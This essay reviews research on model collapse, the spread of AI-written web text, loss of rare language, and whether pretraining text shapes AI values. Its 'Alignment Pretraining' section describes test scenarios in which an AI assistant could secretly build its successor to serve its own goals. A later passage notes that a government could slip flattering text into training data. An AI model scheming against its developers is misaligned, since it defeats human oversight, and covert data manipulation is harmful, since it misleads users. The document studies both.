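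Researchers have disagreed about model collapse partly because they mean different things by it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the worst predictions wrongly assume developers discard their human data after each round, but they still consider the loss of rare material a real danger.

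*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop improving as its training data grows if as little as 0.1% of that data is synthetic. The proof applies to simplified mathematical models and does not cover the filtering that commercial developers do before they train on synthetic text.

Developers have less control over the web pages they collect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share has been growing by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. The estimates come from a sample of more than five million pages and correct for AI detectors' errors. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports a similar rise in two public pretraining datasets after ChatGPT's release.

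The growth is concentrated on obscure sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. The share was 11.6% among the few hundred domains with the most important links, which include the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 27.5% among the least connected. It was also lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones. Pages from established public institutions are therefore a better source of human text than the average web page, although a page that an official edited with AI also counts as AI text.

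### How much human text is enough

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) measured how much human text prevents collapse. Most of the tests used very simple models that predict each word mainly from the two before it, because a researcher can tell exactly which words such a model has seen. The first model learned from passages of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In each of the next twelve rounds, a new model learned from a mixture of the previous model's output and a fresh sample of sentences from the book.

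| Human text in each round | Rare words left after 12 rounds | Rare words in the human part alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – |
| 10% | 49% | 15% |
| 30% | 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% |
| Every earlier text kept | 100% | – |

A small share of human text has a larger effect than its size suggests, because each model also passes on some of what earlier models learned. The last row matters most for an archive. A developer who keeps the old books in the training data loses none of their vocabulary, however much machine text is added, and does not need living authors to preserve it.

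A model cannot learn from old books what has changed since they were written. To test this, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained a small language model on sentences about where they lived. Some of them moved between training rounds. When 40% moved each time and 30% of the text was new and accurate, a model that kept what it had learned in earlier rounds named a city where the person used to live in 21% of cases, compared with at most 3% for a model trained only on up-to-date human text.

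Le also asks who would still do the work of finding new facts. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and finding it yourself takes effort worth c, so people who do their own research end up with 1 − c. People who ask a chatbot spend no effort and are right with probability a. If a is higher than 1 − c, more people ask the chatbot and fewer do research. The next model then learns from text with less new information in it, and a falls. If a is lower than 1 − c, people go back to doing research. Accuracy settles at a = 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the chatbot is right 70% of the time, and people are no better off than before it existed.

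This conclusion depends on simplifying assumptions, mainly that investigating takes everyone the same effort and that nobody checks the chatbot's answers. When the effort differs, people who find research hardest gain from the chatbot. When checking is easy, everyone does much better. With the effort of checking set at 0.05, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. No one has tested the model on real users.

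The equation also suggests an argument for public money that Le does not make. If a grant or a public broadcaster's salary cuts the cost of investigating from 0.3 to 0.2, the chatbot's accuracy should settle at 80% instead of 70%, which would benefit people who never read the original report. This supports paying reporters and researchers. It hardly applies to novelists, whose work does not go out of date in the same way.

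### What disappears first

Much of a literary style consists of rare choices. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two models with 7 billion parameters on their own output for ten rounds and tracked how their language changed. The models lost rare constructions first, and their verbs drifted towards regular forms, as if "dreamt" gave way to "dreamed". Phrasing that depends on the social situation faded before basic grammar did. Languages also become more regular when people pass them down a chain of learners.

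Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This consistency rose for three rounds and then fell by about a third. It held up only when another model kept the passages that worked best as communication, such as those from which a reader could answer questions. Discarding passages at random did not preserve it. The models received no new human writing after the starting text, so the experiment is better evidence of the order in which losses occur than of how fast they would probably happen.

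Small languages reach this point after losing less text. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) warns that communities with little text will be tempted to fill the gap with machine text, and that software meant to remove AI writing may delete unusual human writing instead. Northern Sami, with 42 million words in Norway's collection, is the kind of language at risk. Paying people to write and record in it would add human material that a developer could not get by keeping English novels.

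### Images that drift towards lighthouses

Variety can also shrink without any new training. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected a program that draws pictures from text to one that describes pictures. The first program drew a scene from a prompt, the second described the picture in at most 50 words, and the first drew a new picture from that description. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and there were 700 runs, one for each of 100 varied prompts at each of seven settings for randomness.

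Hintze and colleagues had AI models take turns generating a picture and describing it, with each description used to generate the next picture. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents while trying to sell a fragile peace deal. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, and the last showed an empty, luxurious room in red. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. The researchers sorted the 700 endings into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music". More randomness made the pictures change more from round to round but did not produce new kinds of ending. They also paired each of four picture generators with each of four describers, and all sixteen pairings drifted towards groups of similar pictures.

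The figure of 12 groups is less precise than it sounds, because it depends on a statistical rule for how finely to sort the pictures, and some groups, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery", are broad. The 50-word limit on descriptions also forces out detail, and would do so if people wrote them. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed in 1932 that stories grow simpler and more conventional as people retell them in a chain. Hintze and colleagues did not run a human chain for comparison, so their experiment cannot show that machines flatten pictures more than people do.

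*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes another such loop, in which successive pictures were similar from the second round on. This shows that the loop settled quickly, but not that different starting points lead to the same few scenes.

The computer scientist Elgammal (2026), in *‘Visual elevator music’*, points out that the programs in Hintze's experiment learned nothing new, so it was repeated use that made the pictures less varied. He also says that cultural stagnation is "already happening", but the experiment cannot establish this because no person chose, rejected or changed any of the pictures. A person who rejects a picture of a lighthouse and asks for something odd brings back variation. Hintze and colleagues likewise note that when people pass material along a chain, more variety survives if they can respond to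 one another.

In Brinkmann's terms, the loop copies faithfully enough to keep a picture recognisable from one round to the next, but it has no source of new variation. To prevent this in real life, a funder would need to keep people involved in making and choosing pictures, which would help more than buying more pictures for developers to train on.

### Do values come from pretraining text?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the most direct test so far of whether pretraining text affects how an AI system behaves. They trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (a typical English word is about 1.35 tokens), mostly web text. The versions differed only in the text about AI that they were trained on.

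The first version was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which meant replacing 9.3% of the main training data. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus documents in which AI systems behaved badly or well in difficult situations. These documents made up about 1% of the total, and other AI models wrote them as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

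The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI assistant two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the new system either follow its developers' goals or secretly serve the assistant's own. The researchers had added documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503, to see whether any effect spread. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action before post-training.

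| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random answers would pick the bad action half the time, so the ordinary model, at 45%, seems to have had hardly any preference. Adding stories about bad AI did little more than remove its slight preference against the bad action. Adding stories about good AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-back questions, so the model had not simply memorised the right answers.

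The effect also survived post-training, which was the same for every version. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time and the ordinary version 34%. Oddly, the version that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, possibly because a model that has learned to recognise bad conduct is easier to train out of it.

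The timing of the good examples made little difference. Adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. When they appeared only in the final 1%, the model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. Developers could therefore add such text to a model they had already built. Adding the examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

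The models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. They also used simpler post-training than leading companies, and more extensive post-training might remove the difference. Adding the good examples did not protect models from behaving badly in general after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

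Tice and colleagues found that a small share of well-chosen text changed how a model behaved. This suggests that the choice of text matters, but it gives little support for paying novelists, because machines wrote the text and it described the conduct of AI systems. They did not test whether a novel about a marriage, or a play about loyalty between miners, makes a model kinder or more honest.

The filtered version is the best evidence that human culture influenced the model. Much of what the researchers removed was writing by people about intelligent machines, and the model behaved better without it. They removed fiction together with technical papers and news, so the effect of characters such as HAL 9000 is unknown. If fiction did contribute, it passed on values its authors did not hold. Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke did not endorse HAL's killing of the crew in *2001*, but a model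 that learns what usually follows a description of an AI could learn to expect similar behavior.

### Whose values models express

Values in web text come disproportionately from people who write a lot online, often in English. In a 2024 study, Yan Tao and colleagues asked five versions of OpenAI's GPT questions from international values surveys and compared the answers with those of people around the world. All five versions answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer versions to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to those of that country's people in 71% to 81% of cases.

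Such tests may be less reliable than they look. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that the cultural values a model appeared to hold could change with the format of the questions, and that how closely it matched a country on some topics did not predict how closely it matched on others. A survey in one format could therefore mislead a culture ministry about whether a model shared its citizens' outlook.

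The influence of models on people is easier to observe. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts, some of them with AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. If their texts later went online, a future model could learn from Indian writing that an American-sounding model had already shaped, in a process similar to the one that made Guo's verbs regular.

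Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, doubt that a score can capture culture. They argue that the meaning of a work depends on its context, that several readings can be valid at once, and that some ambiguity is worth keeping. "One person's bias is another person's values," they write. They want evaluations to run repeatedly, include people, and cover how a system is used as well as its output. This approach suits novels better than a survey does. *Anna Karenina* does not contain a position on adultery that a library could supply to a model, and readers have argued about the novel for well over a century.

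Their approach is less useful for deciding what goes into the next training run. A developer can include both sides of an argument, but must still choose how much of each.

### The amount of text involved

The 5 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues added in the main stage of training equal about 37,000 books of 100,000 words. The table converts other quantities in the same way. The figure for Meta's Llama 3, a leading open model in 2024, comes from Schaeffer and colleagues. Developers of today's strongest models rarely publish the size of their training data.

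| Body of text | Tokens | Books of 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand new books | 135 million | 1,000 |
| Documents added in the final 1% of Tice's training | 500 million | 3,700 |
| Documents added in the main stage | 5 billion | 37,000 |
| Norway's latest training collection | 49 billion | 360,000 |
| 1% of Llama 3's training data | 150 billion | 1.1 million |
| All of Llama 3's training data | 15 trillion | 111 million |

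No arts council appears to publish how many words its grants produce in a year. If a generous funder supported a thousand books annually, each year's books would equal about 0.0009% of Llama 3's training data. At that rate, reaching 1% would take more than 1,100 years. Even if all of the estimated 128,000 artists in the United Kingdom, not just the writers, wrote a book every year, each year's books would equal only a little over 0.1%.

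Public broadcasters produce far more words than novelists do. At 150 words a minute, a station that broadcast new talk around the clock would produce about 79 million words a year, equivalent to 790 books of 100,000 words each. Forty stations with eight hours of talk a day would produce about a billion. Much of that would be traffic reports and phone-ins, but it would also include unscripted speech, with regional accents and jokes, that few web pages contain.

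Small quantities of text might still influence a model if developers placed them carefully. The documents that Tice's team added in the final 1% of training made up about 0.09% of all the text their model read. A model the size of Llama 3 would need about 100,000 books if the necessary share stays the same for larger models, or 3,700 if the necessary quantity stays the same. Tice and colleagues list this as an open question, and the answer determines whether a national literature is large enough to have an effect.

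Paying people to write this much would be expensive. If each book took a writer one year on an Irish-style income of about £14,400, then 3,700 books would cost £53 million and 37,000 would cost £533 million, nearly as much as Arts Council England receives from the government. At one dollar per million tokens, a model could generate the 5 billion tokens for $5,000, so a funder whose only aim was to make AI systems behave well would buy the machine text.

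### Who sets the weights

Developers decide how often each text appears in a model's training data, and that choice can matter more than how much writing exists. The Norwegian library repeated every Nynorsk text ten times. Tice's team made stories about well-behaved AI 1% of the training data, a far larger share than they make up on the web. Neither arts councils nor the writers whose books are used have a say in these decisions.

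Developers also weight text when they filter it, so filtering is a form of selection in Brinkmann's sense. Le compared two ways of discarding half of a small model's output before training the next model. After ten rounds, keeping a random half preserved 57% of the rare words, while keeping the half the model rated most probable preserved 5%. A filter that favours text the model rates as probable will remove dialect, experimental prose and other unusual writing. Grant panels that favour familiar styles can also exclude unusual work, but an artist can apply to a different panel, whereas a few companies' filters affect most of the chatbots people use.

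A public body could set the weights openly, as the Norwegian library does by publishing its list, and voters could then object. But governments that have captured a broadcaster would be just as interested in controlling the training data. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that any technique for shaping a model's values can also instil bad ones. A ministry could influence a national model by adding a few thousand books' worth of flattering text that readers would never see. Publishing the data would at least let journalists check for such text.

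A funder who paid artists to write for models would also change what they wrote. The experiment used an average of about 2,800 documents for each question that had good examples, so a novelist on such a scheme might be asked to write another version of a scene in which a robot refuses to lie. The funder would have little reason to pay for stories with an uncertain moral, or for *2001*, which the filter was designed to catch. Judging work by the behavior it taught a model would be much like the Soviet rule that art must be socialist in content.

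Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the model trained on both did well. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered the wrong action and then rejected it, so depictions of moral struggle seem to be useful for training. Developers can therefore leave dark novels in the training data and use software to write the specific examples they need, and arts councils can go on judging plays by what they do for people.

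### The Goethe-Institut workshops

Artists can also influence an AI system directly. The Goethe-Institut, Germany's publicly funded cultural organisation abroad, ran a project in India with the company Gooey.AI from March 2025. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) reports that the project held nine workshops with more than 200 participants and involved 24 organisations.

Participants first asked existing image generators for Indian art. A request for a Mughal miniature, a detailed court painting, usually produced a symmetrical palace and ornate clothes, with little of the story or symbolism of the originals. Distinct regional embroidery styles came out as generic craft. Participants then collected pictures and used them to train LoRAs, small add-ons that adjust a large model without retraining all of it. They used these add-ons to make miniatures of women protesting in New Delhi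 and riding bicycles.

The software let people write prompts in Hindi and showed how much water and electricity each run used. At a later workshop in London, participants could choose whether to share their pictures to train future models. They also helped write a manifesto calling for transparency and fair pay, though companies are not required to follow it.

The people who ran the project wrote the report, and it includes no outside judgment of whether the new pictures were better. The add-ons run on a commercial model whose training data nobody at the workshops could inspect. They affect only the people who use them, and the model will keep producing palaces for everyone else unless its developer trains on what the workshops shared. But an embroiderer who took part could compare the model's output before and after adding her own work and decide what to change, which a novelist whose book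 enters a pretraining collection cannot do.
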